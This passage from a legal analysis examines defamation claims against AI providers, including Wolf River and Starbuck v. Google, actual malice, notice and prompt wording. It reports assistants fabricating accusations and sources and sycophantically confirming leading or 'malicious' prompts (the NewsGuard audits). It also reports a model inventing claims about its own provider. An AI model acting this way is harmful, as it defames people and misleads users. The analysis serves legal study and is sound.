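Four of the company's executives joined the suit in May 2025, alleging that AI Overviews had falsely reported lawsuits against them personally. They can claim for humiliation, which the company also claimed in its original complaint. But one of the searches they relied on, made a week before they joined, combined the attorney general, the finance chief's name and the word "lawsuit". Google could argue that no ordinary customer would have searched for that combination.

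Google denied liability. Its defences include Section 230, the First Amendment and the argument that Wolf River failed to limit its own losses. Google told the press it had acted quickly to fix the problem, but a search in November 2025 still produced the false claim about a lawsuit, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a syndicated *New York Times* report.

The proceedings so far have been about which court should hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court on 9 June 2025, as a defendant from another state may do when more than $75,000 is at stake. Google had 30 days to do this once it could tell that the case qualified. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the 30 days had begun on 14 March 2025 with the $24.7 million letter, so Google was almost two months late. He sent the case back to the Minnesota state court. As of early December 2026,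 no court appears to have ruled on whether Google defamed Wolf River.

The Volokh Conspiracy calls Wolf River's case much stronger than earlier ones because the company seems to be a private figure and has evidence of real losses. Legal experts interviewed for the *New York Times* report also called it particularly strong. The losses distinguish it from *Walters*, where the plaintiff testified that he had suffered no harm.

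Wolf River's status as a private company may help it less than these comments suggest. It is the state's largest solar contractor and, according to the *Star Tribune* article, advertises heavily on the radio. Google could also rely on *Jadwin*, though it would have to persuade the court that it is a media defendant when its AI writes an overview. Minnesota's highest court held in *Maethner v. Someplace Safe* (2019) that private plaintiffs must prove actual malice to recover presumed damages on matters of public concern. So even if negligence is enough for liability, Wolf River may have to prove what it lost.

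### Tracing a lost customer to a reply

To recover for a particular lost customer, a company has to establish four things:

1. The assistant made the false statement.
2. The customer read it, or heard it from someone who had.
3. The customer left because of it.
4. The customer would otherwise have paid, and the company would have made a profit.

Wolf River could deal with the first point by repeating the searches and saving dated copies. The Star reports that Wolf River's sales staff learned about the second and third by asking customers why they had cancelled. The company recorded each contract number, the reason given and the price. Courts will often accept a customer's stated reason as evidence of motive, but Google would probably want to question the customer.

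The customer with the $150,000 contract is the best example, because they cited the specific accusations on Google and left even after hearing the denial. The non-profit's cancellation is weaker evidence. The non-profit mentioned lawsuits involving the attorney general's office, but Wolf River doesn't quote any mention of Google. Another customer sent a screenshot of an overview, but the complaint doesn't connect it to a lost contract.

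Other people had also started to repeat the accusation. A Reddit user wrote in February 2025 that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and by 5 March the post appeared among Google's ordinary search results. Wolf River's chief executive said competitors were telling potential clients the same thing. A customer who "Googled" the company may have read the Reddit post and ignored the overview. Under the Restatement, Google could be liable for harm from repetition that it should reasonably have expected, but Wolf River would have to show that the Reddit user or competitor got the story from Google. Google could also blame the harm on critical customer reviews or real news about fraud by other solar companies.

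Private chats make almost every step harder, because Halden cannot see a homeowner's conversation or count on reproducing it. Wolf River noticed its problem because customers were cancelling signed contracts, but a homeowner who has only asked for a quote can stop replying. Halden's best option is to ask people who turn down a quote whether they looked the firm up and, if so, to request a screenshot that includes the question they asked.

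A court could order the provider to hand over its records. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in late 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Records like these might show how often an assistant accused Halden, but not which users went on to hire another roofer after reading the accusation. Identifying the users would let Halden find out, but it would also expose people who had only asked about a roofer in private, so a judge might refuse.

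### England, Australia and Germany

In England, only organizations that trade for profit must show serious financial loss. A person can meet the general requirement of serious harm without having lost money. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019) that courts must consider a statement's actual or likely effects as well as the meaning of its words.

A company does not always need a full set of accounts to show this. In *Brett Wilson v Persons Unknown* (2015), a London law firm won its claim over accusations on a hostile website, partly because a potential client had withdrawn after seeing them. The judge could infer that others would do the same. There is much less basis for that inference when only one homeowner has seen the reply.

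In Australia, a for-profit company can sue for defamation only if it has fewer than ten employees and is not connected to a larger group. In most states, it must also show serious financial loss. Halden might qualify if it is small enough, but a company of Wolf River's size would not. Such a company could still sue for injurious falsehood, which requires malice and actual loss, and its executives could sue for defamation themselves if readers would recognise them.

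German courts recognise a right of personality for companies, but it protects only their social and economic standing, so it is narrower than a person's. The Civil Code also covers false factual claims that endanger someone's credit or livelihood. The Munich publishers obtained their injunction without identifying any lost customers. Damages are harder to get, partly because a company must prove financial loss. Courts can compensate a person for a serious violation of personality rights without such loss, but they generally don't do this for companies.

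For a company that can't find its lost customers, Germany therefore offers the most practical remedy of the three. An injunction won't replace the jobs the company has already lost, but it can prevent further losses.

### Data-protection claims

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union another option that companies lack. It requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, and it lets people ask for false data to be corrected or erased and claim compensation for damage from a violation. Personal data means information about an identifiable human being, and the GDPR expressly excludes data about companies as such.

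A data-protection claim doesn't require publication to a third party. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen in Norway, which applies the GDPR. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. Even if nobody else saw that reply, it could violate the GDPR's duty of accuracy.

If an assistant told European users that Halden's owner keeps customers' deposits, she could rely on the GDPR, but the company could not. The distinction is less clear when a firm is named after its owner. In *Schecke* (2010), the EU's highest court held that a partnership could rely on data-protection rights because its official name identified its partners. "Maria Halden Roofing" might therefore have a claim where "Halden Roofing" would not. Correcting one false answer without retraining the model is a separate difficulty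 for the provider.

### What Halden Roofing could claim

Suppose Halden gives 50 quotes every three months and normally wins 20 jobs at $18,000 each. Each job costs $13,500 in labour and materials, leaving $4,500. During three months in which an assistant often endorses the accusation, Halden wins only 15 jobs. Other local roofers win a tenth fewer jobs than usual from the same number of quotes in that period, so Halden could have expected 18 jobs without the accusation. Two homeowners tell the firm that they went elsewhere because of the assistant.

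| Measure of loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Price of all missing jobs | 5 × $18,000 | $90,000 |
| Profit on all missing jobs | 5 × $4,500 | $22,500 |
| Profit after allowing for the slow market | 3 × $4,500 | $13,500 |
| Profit on the two identified customers | 2 × $4,500 | $9,000 |

The $90,000 figure is impressive but the least useful, because it includes money Halden would have spent on the jobs. The $9,000 is the safest claim, provided the two homeowners testify. To claim $13,500, Halden would have to persuade a court that the accusation also drove away a third customer, whom nobody can name.

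The sales figures alone would not prove that. If Halden has a 36 per cent chance of winning each quote, chance alone will leave it with 15 or fewer jobs from 50 quotes about 23 per cent of the time. If the same pattern continues for a year, Halden wins 60 jobs from 200 quotes instead of the expected 72. That would happen by chance only about 5 per cent of the time, which is much stronger evidence, but the firm would have it only after a year of lost business.

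In England, Halden would have to show that the loss was serious for a firm that normally makes $360,000 a year on its jobs, before rent and other overheads. A loss of $13,500 is less than 4 per cent of that and probably not enough. Losses at the same rate for a full year would total $54,000, or 15 per cent, which would give Halden a reasonable argument. In the United States, if the court treats the accusation as a private matter, as in *Greenmoss*, a jury could award presumed damages above any figure in the table. Otherwise, Halden may spend more on lawyers than the $9,000 it can safely prove, unless it can prove actual malice.

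## What the provider knew: negligence, actual malice and notice

Public figures who sue an AI provider in the United States have difficulty proving actual malice, because a language model has no state of mind and employees rarely see its replies. When an assistant wrongly agrees with a user that Halden Roofing takes deposits and vanishes, probably nobody at the provider has thought about Halden. The accused party therefore has to show what people at the provider already knew. The most direct way to inform them is to send a notice identifying the specific false statement the assistant is making.

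### How courts judge what a publisher knew

The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) concerned a newspaper advertisement that got some details wrong about police action against civil rights demonstrators in Montgomery, Alabama. The elected commissioner who supervised the police sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict because it feared that officials would use libel suits to silence their critics. It required officials to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

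The *Times* could have found the errors by checking its own archive, which contained accurate articles about the same events. The Court held that the archive did not prove knowledge, because the commissioner had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had acted with actual malice. The newspaper's failure to retract when he demanded it did not prove malice either, although the Court left open whether such a failure might do so in another case.

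The leading case on recklessness is the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). A Louisiana politician read out a union member's claim on television that money had passed between a union leader and a deputy sheriff. The claim was false and the politician hadn't checked it, but he won the case. Kirtley's encyclopedia article *St. Amant v. Thompson* (2009) explains that failing to investigate isn't enough to show recklessness. The speaker must have "entertained serious doubts" about whether the statement was true. The Court added that speakers can't escape liability just by insisting they believed a story, for example if they made it up or if only a reckless person would have repeated it.

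In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the case that restricted presumed damages, a magazine had falsely called a Chicago lawyer a Communist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Supreme Court said public figures must prove more than a private plaintiff like him because they have usually chosen public life and because they can answer false accusations through the press. The second reason doesn't fit private chats well, since even a celebrity can't answer an accusation in a conversation they never see.

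### Who has to know

The "brought home" rule prevents a plaintiff from combining what different employees knew. In 2007, Yale told journalists that a fax confirming a Korean art professor's doctorate was a forgery. A Yale administrator had sent it by mistake two years earlier. Dongguk University, which had hired the professor, sued for defamation. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because Dongguk could not prove that the people behind Yale's statements knew they were false or seriously doubted them, however careless they had been.

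An assistant's reply has no reporter or editor, as a newspaper article does. The people responsible for it might be the engineers who train the model, the staff who handle complaints and adjust filters, or the executives who keep the product running. If only the engineers' knowledge counts, a letter to the legal department doesn't prove that the company knew until a lawyer forwards it to them, and a company could protect itself by never forwarding anything.

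In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. The newspaper in that case had not interviewed a key witness or listened to a recording that could have shown its story was false.

Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* suggests a broader defence for AI companies, which is to argue that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot be malicious or reckless. This argument is persuasive the first time an assistant invents an accusation, but much less so once employees know about the accusation and choose to leave the assistant as it is.

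Halden would find this easier as a private firm, because negligence does not usually depend on what any one employee believed. A jury could find that the company handled complaints carelessly even if nobody there had read Halden's complaint.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for more than $15 million. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products allegedly generated about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. They included accusations of rape, an invented conviction for assault and a story that he had shot a man in the leg over a parking space. At least one reply followed a leading prompt. A user asked how many victims Starbuck had, and Google's Gemma model generated the reply that at least eight women had come forward.

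Starbuck alleges that he had warned Google four times before any of these statements.

| Date | Notice | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Posts on X about Bard, Google's assistant at the time, which had linked him to a white supremacist | Google's accounts, its chief executive and its chief scientist, all tagged; a Google employee then asked him for details by email |
| 22 February 2024 | Another post on X about Bard | A senior director for Bard, who then followed him on X |
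| 31 July 2025 | Letter from his lawyers | Google's legal department |
| 12 August 2025 | Another letter from his lawyers | Google's legal department |

The employee wrote to Starbuck in February 2024 that she had tried to help and had just resigned.

Google asked the court to dismiss the suit and assumed, for that purpose only, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Adams denied the request on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, whereas federal courts require a plausible claim. Delaware's lower standard affected all three of Google's arguments.

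Google argued that the law of Tennessee, Starbuck's home state, required him to describe real damage and that he had not done so. Adams found that emotional distress is enough in Tennessee. Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack his family, and he had already received death threats.

Google also argued that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not identified who received the statements. He had described two people who approached him, one from a mothers' group where someone had looked him up with Google's AI, and another who believed, because of Google's AI, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He also cited output from Gemini, Google's assistant, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on an assistant he accused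 of constantly making things up. Adams thought it at least possible that the figure was correct, and inferred that some of those users had received some of the 22 statements.

Google's remaining argument was that Starbuck had not alleged enough to show actual malice. It said its disclaimers ruled out malice, but Adams refused to consider them because nothing before her showed what they contained or who had seen them. Google also objected that Starbuck had not revealed the contents of his lawyers' letters, and that the letters had gone to its legal department. Adams answered that the letters might have described the same accusations and reached the people who police the assistants' output, and that those people might then have failed to act when they could have. She was not convinced that Google's lawyers fell outside that group.

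Starbuck will have to prove every step of that scenario. Both letters came before all 22 statements, so they could have described the same accusations only if the assistants had already made them. Adams noted that Starbuck is vague about what the assistants generated between February 2024 and July 2025.

Adams also counted the assistants' invented newspaper articles as support for actual malice, because courts have treated fabrication that way before. The inference is weaker for a language model, because a reporter who invents a source knows that it doesn't exist, while a provider's employees may not know that the model has invented one.

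The ruling allows Starbuck to gather evidence and settles little else. Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can defame, what effect Google's disclaimers had, who at Google was responsible for the statements or whether any of those people knew they were false. She also did not require Starbuck to explain how Google could have prevented the statements. Discussing the case six days later, Volokh and Bambauer pointed out that Delaware's rules are unusually permissive at this stage. A federal judge might well have rejected the 2,843,917 figure as implausible.

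Starbuck is suing only over the 22 statements from 2025, more than a year after Google dropped the Bard name. Some public accounts of the case are misleading on this point. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the claims as being about Bard. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a Google spokesperson told the press that most of the allegations concerned Bard's hallucinations, which the company had addressed in 2023.

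There appears to have been no further ruling in the case as of early December 2026. Starbuck will need to find the two people who approached him, and his lawyer told the court that this is "probably our problem at that stage". His similar suit against Meta settled in August 2025, so it won't provide a precedent.

### Gemini's statements about its own bias

Starbuck's most unusual evidence of malice is Gemini's own output. A reply to a prompt in September 2025 attributed Gemini's false statements about him to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Later output added that Google wanted to silence a critic. Without evidence on the question, Adams would not rule out that an AI can examine its own design and report on it accurately. She wrote that if the report was right, Google had acted deliberately.

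In *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute calls this theory "sensational", the word Adams had used. Volokh objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that the AI's supposed admissions are "red herrings" because an AI's statements about the facts or the law are not evidence of either. Actual malice depends on what Google knew, not on anything its AI generated.

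Volokh is probably right, and Starbuck's complaint supports him. When Starbuck asked Bard in 2023 whether it had lied about him, Bard answered that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised, but according to Starbuck, Google had done neither. If Bard invented that apology, an assistant could just as easily invent a conspiracy by Google's executives. A model also has no obvious way to learn the executives' motives, and it generates text about them as it generates any other text.

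Sycophancy is another possible explanation. The complaint does not reproduce the prompt that led to Gemini's statement about bias. If the user suggested that Google had engineered the errors, Gemini may have endorsed a false accusation against its own provider.

A comparison in the complaint is somewhat better evidence. Bard produced arguments for executing Starbuck but refused to produce them for executing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman. If this test were repeated many times with dozens of politicians and activists from both parties, a consistent difference would be evidence of bias, though not necessarily intentional bias. Google's internal messages and training instructions would be much better evidence of intent.

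The assistants' retractions might still help to prove negligence. On 14 August 2025, Gemma withdrew an accusation of sexual abuse as a fabrication when the user pressed it, then made similar accusations later that day. Starbuck could argue that a simple second check would have caught the error. But a sycophantic model might also withdraw a true statement under pressure, so he would need to show that the check could tell true statements from false ones.

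### Knowing that models make mistakes

Every provider knows that its models sometimes produce falsehoods, and most warn users about it. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, argued that releasing such a product was itself reckless or at least negligent.

The *St. Amant* test is whether someone seriously doubted the statement that the plaintiff is suing over. Suppose an assistant gives a billion replies a day, and one in 100,000 falsely accuses someone of something disgraceful. The provider can be practically certain that its assistant will make about 10,000 false accusations tomorrow. But the chance that any given reply contains one is 0.001 per cent, so this knowledge gives nobody a reason to doubt a particular reply.

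The Georgia judge in Walters's case took this view. AEI reports that she required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output would probably be false. But Loeb & Loeb also quote looser wording from her ruling, which requires only that the publisher "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information.

That wording could support a narrower version of Walters's argument. Suppose the provider's tests show that when its assistant reports an official investigation into a small local firm, it has invented the investigation six times out of ten. The provider then knows that such a report is probably false, even if nobody there has heard of Halden. Releasing the assistant unchanged would come fairly close to publishing with serious doubts. An accused party would need the provider's test results to make this argument, which no court appears to have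 considered yet.

To show negligence, the accused party doesn't have to prove that anyone doubted the reply. In a passage that Goldman quotes, the Georgia judge still rejected Walters's argument because it would make a provider liable for every error "no matter the care it took". That reasoning is a good answer to the claim that nobody should release a language model at all, but not to a plaintiff's claim that the provider left out a particular safeguard.

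Starbuck makes a similar argument, alleging that other companies' assistants consulted public sources, told users that Google's accusations were false and refused to repeat them. If he can prove this, he will have the evidence of better industry practice that Walters lacked. But he is a public figure, so negligence alone won't be enough. The same comparison would be more useful to a private firm like Halden.

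Goldman warns that judging providers by industry practice favours the largest ones, because a company like OpenAI more or less sets the standard that courts then apply to it. In general negligence law, however, following industry practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried such radios then, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Courts don't always apply this reasoning to defamation, and some judge publishers only by the practices of their own profession.

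### What a specific notice proves

If Halden sends the provider a notice with proof that it has finished every job for which it took a deposit, the provider knows that any reply endorsing this accusation is false, and no longer has to estimate how often its assistant is wrong across a billion replies. In Starbuck's case, Volokh thinks that continuing to publish the false statements after executives and lawyers actually knew of them might be enough for actual malice.

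A notice that only denies the accusation proves little. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court held that journalists need not believe the people they accuse, since denials are common. If Halden writes only "We do not keep deposits", the provider might reasonably remain unsure. Finished contracts and a statement from the attorney general's office that it isn't investigating the firm would be much harder to ignore.

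Denials should probably carry more weight against an AI provider than against a newspaper, at least when the assistant has invented the accusation. An editor can weigh a denial against what the reporter's sources said, but a provider that looks for the source of an invented accusation will find none, which gives it good reason to doubt the accusation. If the provider refuses to look, the accused party can cite *Harte-Hanks*.

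The accused party must also show that the right people received the notice and understood it. The voting machine company Dominion repeatedly told Fox News that claims Dominion had rigged the 2020 election were false, but its case also relied on internal messages in which Fox hosts and executives dismissed those claims. In 2023, a Delaware judge left the question of actual malice to a jury, and Fox settled for $787.5 million. In a case about an assistant, the equivalent evidence might be a support ticket in which an employee confirmed the error and closed the complaint without doing anything.

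Giving notice that an accusation is false helps the accused party more in a suit against an AI provider than in one against a news website. In *Pippen v. NBCUniversal Media* (2013), the basketball player Scottie Pippen had told publishers that their online reports of his bankruptcy were false, but they left the reports up. A federal appeals court held that this did not prove actual malice, which depends on what the publishers knew when they first posted the reports. An assistant writes a new reply for each user, so each reply after the notice is probably a new publication by a company that has been told the accusation is false.

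A notice can help a private firm such as Halden show negligence, and Halden would not have to prove that anyone at the provider believed the complaint. A provider that ignores a clear and well-supported complaint may be negligent because a careful company would have read it.

### From one model to the next

Providers replace their models often, so the model that repeats an accusation may not be the one the accused party complained about. Starbuck argues that his posts about Bard put Google on notice about Gemini too. Google combined the two under the Gemini name in February 2024, so Adams reasoned that they might share a defamatory design. She refused to disregard the posts entirely but did not decide how much they prove.

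Starbuck's earlier complaints probably don't prove much about whether Google knew the 22 statements were false. He had complained that Bard linked him to a white supremacist, whereas the later statements accused him mostly of sexual assault, other crimes and taking part in the Capitol riot. Google could know that the earlier claim was false without knowing whether the later ones were true. His February 2024 post was also about 18 months old when the first of the 22 statements appeared.

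The argument would be much stronger if the new model repeated the old accusation. The people who read Halden's letter about deposits would still know about it after the company released a new model. They might sincerely believe that the new model had solved the problem, which would count against actual malice, especially if they had tested it. If they had assumed this without testing, Halden would have a reasonable case for negligence, because the provider had the old complaint and could have checked whether the new model made the same mistake.

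Notice of a model's general tendency to make things up falls between these cases. Starbuck told Google in his posts that its assistant invented stories about him in particular. The posts didn't identify any later statement as false, but they may have given Google a reason to take more care with his name than with others.

### When the assistant keeps inventing new versions

Someone who objects to a newspaper article is objecting to fixed wording, but an AI assistant can repeat an accusation in different words or replace it with a new one. Google's AI said that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot on four separate occasions listed in his complaint (15, 20, 21 and 27 August 2025). A notice proving that he was in Tennessee on the day of the riot would have shown that all four statements were false.

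The sexual assault stories changed more. On 21 August, Gemma named a woman who had supposedly accused Starbuck of abusing her when she was a teenager in a youth group. Five days later, Gemini named a different woman, whom he had supposedly raped after a concert in Nashville. Starbuck says both accusations were invented. If a notice had disproved only the youth group story, Google would not have learned from it that the concert story was false. A notice establishing that nobody had ever accused him of sexual assault would have covered both. An accused party should therefore describe the accusation broadly enough to include likely variations, but not so broadly that the notice becomes a general complaint about errors.

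The same problem affects court orders. Starbuck wants a permanent injunction against repeating any statement that the court finds defamatory. Delaware requires such an order to be no wider than what the court has found, so an order about the youth group story might not cover the concert story.

A repeated falsehood doesn't prove that the provider ignored the notice. Suppose 500 people a month ask an assistant whether Halden keeps deposits, and it wrongly answers "yes" to 20 per cent of them. After Halden's notice, the provider reduces the rate to 2 per cent. False replies fall from about 100 a month to 10, but the chance of at least one each month is still above 99.9 per cent. If an employee checks the fix by asking the question ten times, the chance of seeing no error is about 82 per cent, and the employee might sincerely but wrongly report that the problem was gone.

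A provider that made a real effort of this kind was probably not reckless. Whether it was careful enough depends on what else it could reasonably have done and whether it kept checking. James Keene sued in 2025 over statements about him in Google's AI Overviews. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that in June 2026 an overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. If he proves this, Google will struggle to explain the repetition as an unforeseeable variation.

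Halden's notice could also be evidence of the provider's knowledge when a different user makes the next accusation. A homeowner who writes "They take deposits and vanish, don't they?" has no way of knowing that Halden disproved this a month ago, but the provider does. The provider would therefore have difficulty blaming the homeowner's suggestion for the assistant's "yes".

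## How the user's wording changes the reply and the provider's fault

People who ask an assistant about an accusation often show which answer they expect. In published tests, assistants repeated falsehoods far more often when the prompt asked for them, and apparently somewhat more often when the prompt assumed they were true. Providers have argued that a user who steers an assistant towards a falsehood is responsible for the result. That argument is weak for a question like "They take deposits and vanish, don't they?", because people often ask such questions and providers know that their assistants tend to agree. The argument is much stronger when a user has deliberately worked around the assistant's safeguards.

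### Neutral, leading and malicious prompts

The most direct figures come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells data about false claims. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes NewsGuard's audit of three voice assistants: ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. The researchers tested 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. They put each claim to the assistants as a neutral question, a leading question and a "malicious" prompt asking for a radio script containing the falsehood.

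According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated the falsehood in reply to 5 per cent of neutral prompts and 45 to 50 per cent of malicious ones. Their overall rates were 22 and 23 per cent. Neutral, leading and malicious prompts each made up a third of the total, so the rate for leading questions can be calculated by subtraction.

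| Prompt | False replies, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live combined |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 40 (5 per cent) |
| Leading | 6 of 40 (15 per cent) |
| Malicious | 19 of 40 (about 48 per cent) |

The results for neutral and leading questions differ by only four replies, which could be chance. The increase for malicious prompts is too large to be chance.

Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims. Blachez and colleagues attribute this to its access to accurate news sources. A falsely accused person or organization could use this result to argue that other providers could have done better. But the audit used only false claims, so it doesn't show how often Alexa+ would refuse to write about a true one.

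NewsGuard audits text assistants in a similar way, testing each one with 30 prompts based on ten false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading assistants repeated falsehoods in 35 per cent of their replies in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28 per cent for 11 assistants in January 2026. These averages combine all three kinds of prompt. A third of the prompts ask for false content outright, which is probably a much larger share than among ordinary users, so the 35 per cent rate is not an estimate of a homeowner's chance of getting a false answer.

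Part of the increase came from assistants no longer declining to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that they declined 31 per cent of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. They answered the other 69 per cent in 2024, and about 26 per cent of those answers (18 ÷ 69) contained the falsehood. If they had given the falsehood at the same rate on the prompts they declined, answering every prompt would have raised the overall rate from 18 to 26 per cent, about half of the increase. A court could examine a provider's choice to train its assistant to answer every question.

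NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a reply as misinformation even if the assistant repeats the claim with a caveat urging caution. This strict count is quite suitable for defamation, since a person who repeats a libel doesn't escape liability by expressing doubt. Someone who thinks a caveat is enough would consider the rates too high.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that some of the August 2025 prompts were about companies and brands, but none of these rates covers only accusations against a named company. NewsGuard also chooses falsehoods that are already spreading online, so an assistant that searches the web may find both the falsehood and articles that debunk it. If a homeowner merely suspects Halden Roofing, the assistant has no correction to find, though there may also be no false article for it to copy.

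A leading question about an obscure roofer may also be riskier than one about a well-known news story, because a model is more likely to go along with the user when it is unsure of the answer, as Guo and colleagues found with exam questions.

### What a provider has to foresee

A careless company is normally liable only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen, but the details needn't be foreseeable. A provider can be liable even if it couldn't have predicted that its assistant would accuse Halden of keeping deposits, as long as it could have predicted that the assistant would falsely accuse real businesses of dishonesty.

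The provider might accept this and still argue that the user's prompt broke the chain of causation. It designed and released the assistant months earlier, and nothing happened to Halden until a user typed the accusation. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause. An intervening cause frees the first wrongdoer from liability only if it was so unexpected that blaming the first wrongdoer would be unfair. Lawyers then call it a superseding cause.

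In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and drove into a street excavation, badly injuring a worker. The contractor, which had protected the site with a single wooden barricade, blamed the driver. New York's highest court agreed that the contractor was liable even if the driver had also been careless, because a proper barrier was supposed to keep cars out of the site.

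The same reasoning seems to apply to sycophancy. If a provider was careless because it released an assistant that agrees with false suggestions, it should have expected users to make such suggestions and can hardly call one extraordinary.

In a defamation case, timing also weakens the provider's argument that the user's prompt was an intervening cause. The wrongful act is publishing the false reply, and the prompt comes before it, not between the publication and the lost roofing job. The argument makes more sense in an ordinary negligence claim, where the plaintiff complains about how the company designed the product.

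A provider isn't negligent just because it could foresee a falsehood. In *Walters*, OpenAI could foresee errors and still won, partly because Walters hadn't shown what else a careful company would have done. Showing that the provider could foresee the falsehood helps a plaintiff who is a public figure even less, because public figures have to prove actual malice.

### The neutral question and Google's Gemma

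The provider can't sensibly blame the user for an accusation made in reply to a neutral question like "Is Halden Roofing reliable?", so it has to defend the care it took.

A question that supplies few details can still lead a model to produce a detailed accusation. On 30 October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive to complain about Gemma, a family of models that Google offers mainly to developers. Blackburn (2025) reports that someone asked Gemma, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma replied that, during her 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had alleged that she pressured him to obtain prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts.

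Blackburn wrote that no such trooper existed, that nobody had ever made the accusation, and that the campaign had taken place in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to supposed news articles, but they led to error pages and unrelated stories.

The question allowed "no" as an answer, so it was not strictly a leading prompt. But it named the accusation, and Gemma built a story around it. NewsGuard's neutral prompts similarly ask about a false claim without assuming that it is true, according to Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability*, which covers an audit of the French assistant Le Chat. Le Chat still repeated about 10 per cent of the claims in reply to such prompts. A question like "Is Halden Roofing reliable?" mentions no accusation and is probably safer than any of the prompts in these audits.

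Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but left it available to developers who build it into their own software. Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio after senator accuses model* reports Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use Google had not intended.

A company can foresee uses it doesn't intend, just as furniture makers know that people stand on chairs. Anyone who puts a question box on a public website can expect factual questions, including unpleasant ones about politicians. Google's explanation better supports the point that a developer testing an experimental model has less reason than a voter using a finished product to take the reply as fact.

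On 29 October, the day before Blackburn's letter, a Google vice president told a Senate committee that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them. This is good evidence that Google could foresee false accusations in general, but not that anyone there knew about this one. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) announced a second letter on 21 November, in which she complained that Google had failed to respond meaningfully. In her first letter, she demanded an explanation and a list of preventive measures, not damages. She also didn't identify who had typed the question, which would matter in court if it was someone working for her.

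### Leading questions as ordinary use

When a user asks a leading question, the provider can at least point out that the accusation came from the user. In the Munich case, Google could not fully make this argument because its own autocomplete supplied the accusing word.

Checking a suspicion is an ordinary reason to use an assistant. A homeowner who has read a bad review, for example, is unlikely to phrase her question neutrally. Critics have accused NewsGuard of designing its leading prompts to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that the prompts reflect real use, because some people "turn to chatbots to validate their underlying beliefs". NewsGuard has an interest in defending its method, but its description is hard to dispute.

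Providers also know that their assistants can be too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it had made the model too agreeable. After an episode like that, a provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an assistant agreeing with a false suggestion. If anything, common leading questions require more of a careful provider, since it should test its product on the prompts people actually use.

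The user's wording can still make an ordinary negligence claim harder for Halden, which has to show that proper care would probably have prevented this particular reply. Suppose the assistant wrongly answers "yes" to 15 per cent of leading questions about honest firms, and a reasonable precaution would have reduced that to 5 per cent. The precaution would have prevented ten of every fifteen false confirmations, so it probably would have prevented the one about Halden. If it would have reduced the rate only to 10 per cent, it would have prevented five of every fifteen, and Halden would probably lose even though the provider had been careless.

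The missing precaution would have to cut the error rate by more than half. A court hearing a defamation claim might not require this, because it would mainly ask whether the provider took reasonable care before publishing. Still, failing to take a precaution that hardly works is weak evidence of negligence.

### Users who insist

Suppose a user writes, "Halden Roofing takes people's deposits and vanishes. Tell me I'm right." The user is asking for agreement rather than information, so the provider can argue that the reply "You're right" only gave the user what they wanted.

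A user's demand for agreement doesn't make the reply any harder to foresee, since an assistant that tends to agree will surely have some users who demand it. The demand also doesn't normally excuse a false statement about someone else. For example, an accountant whose client says "Tell my investors I'm solvent" still has to check the accounts.

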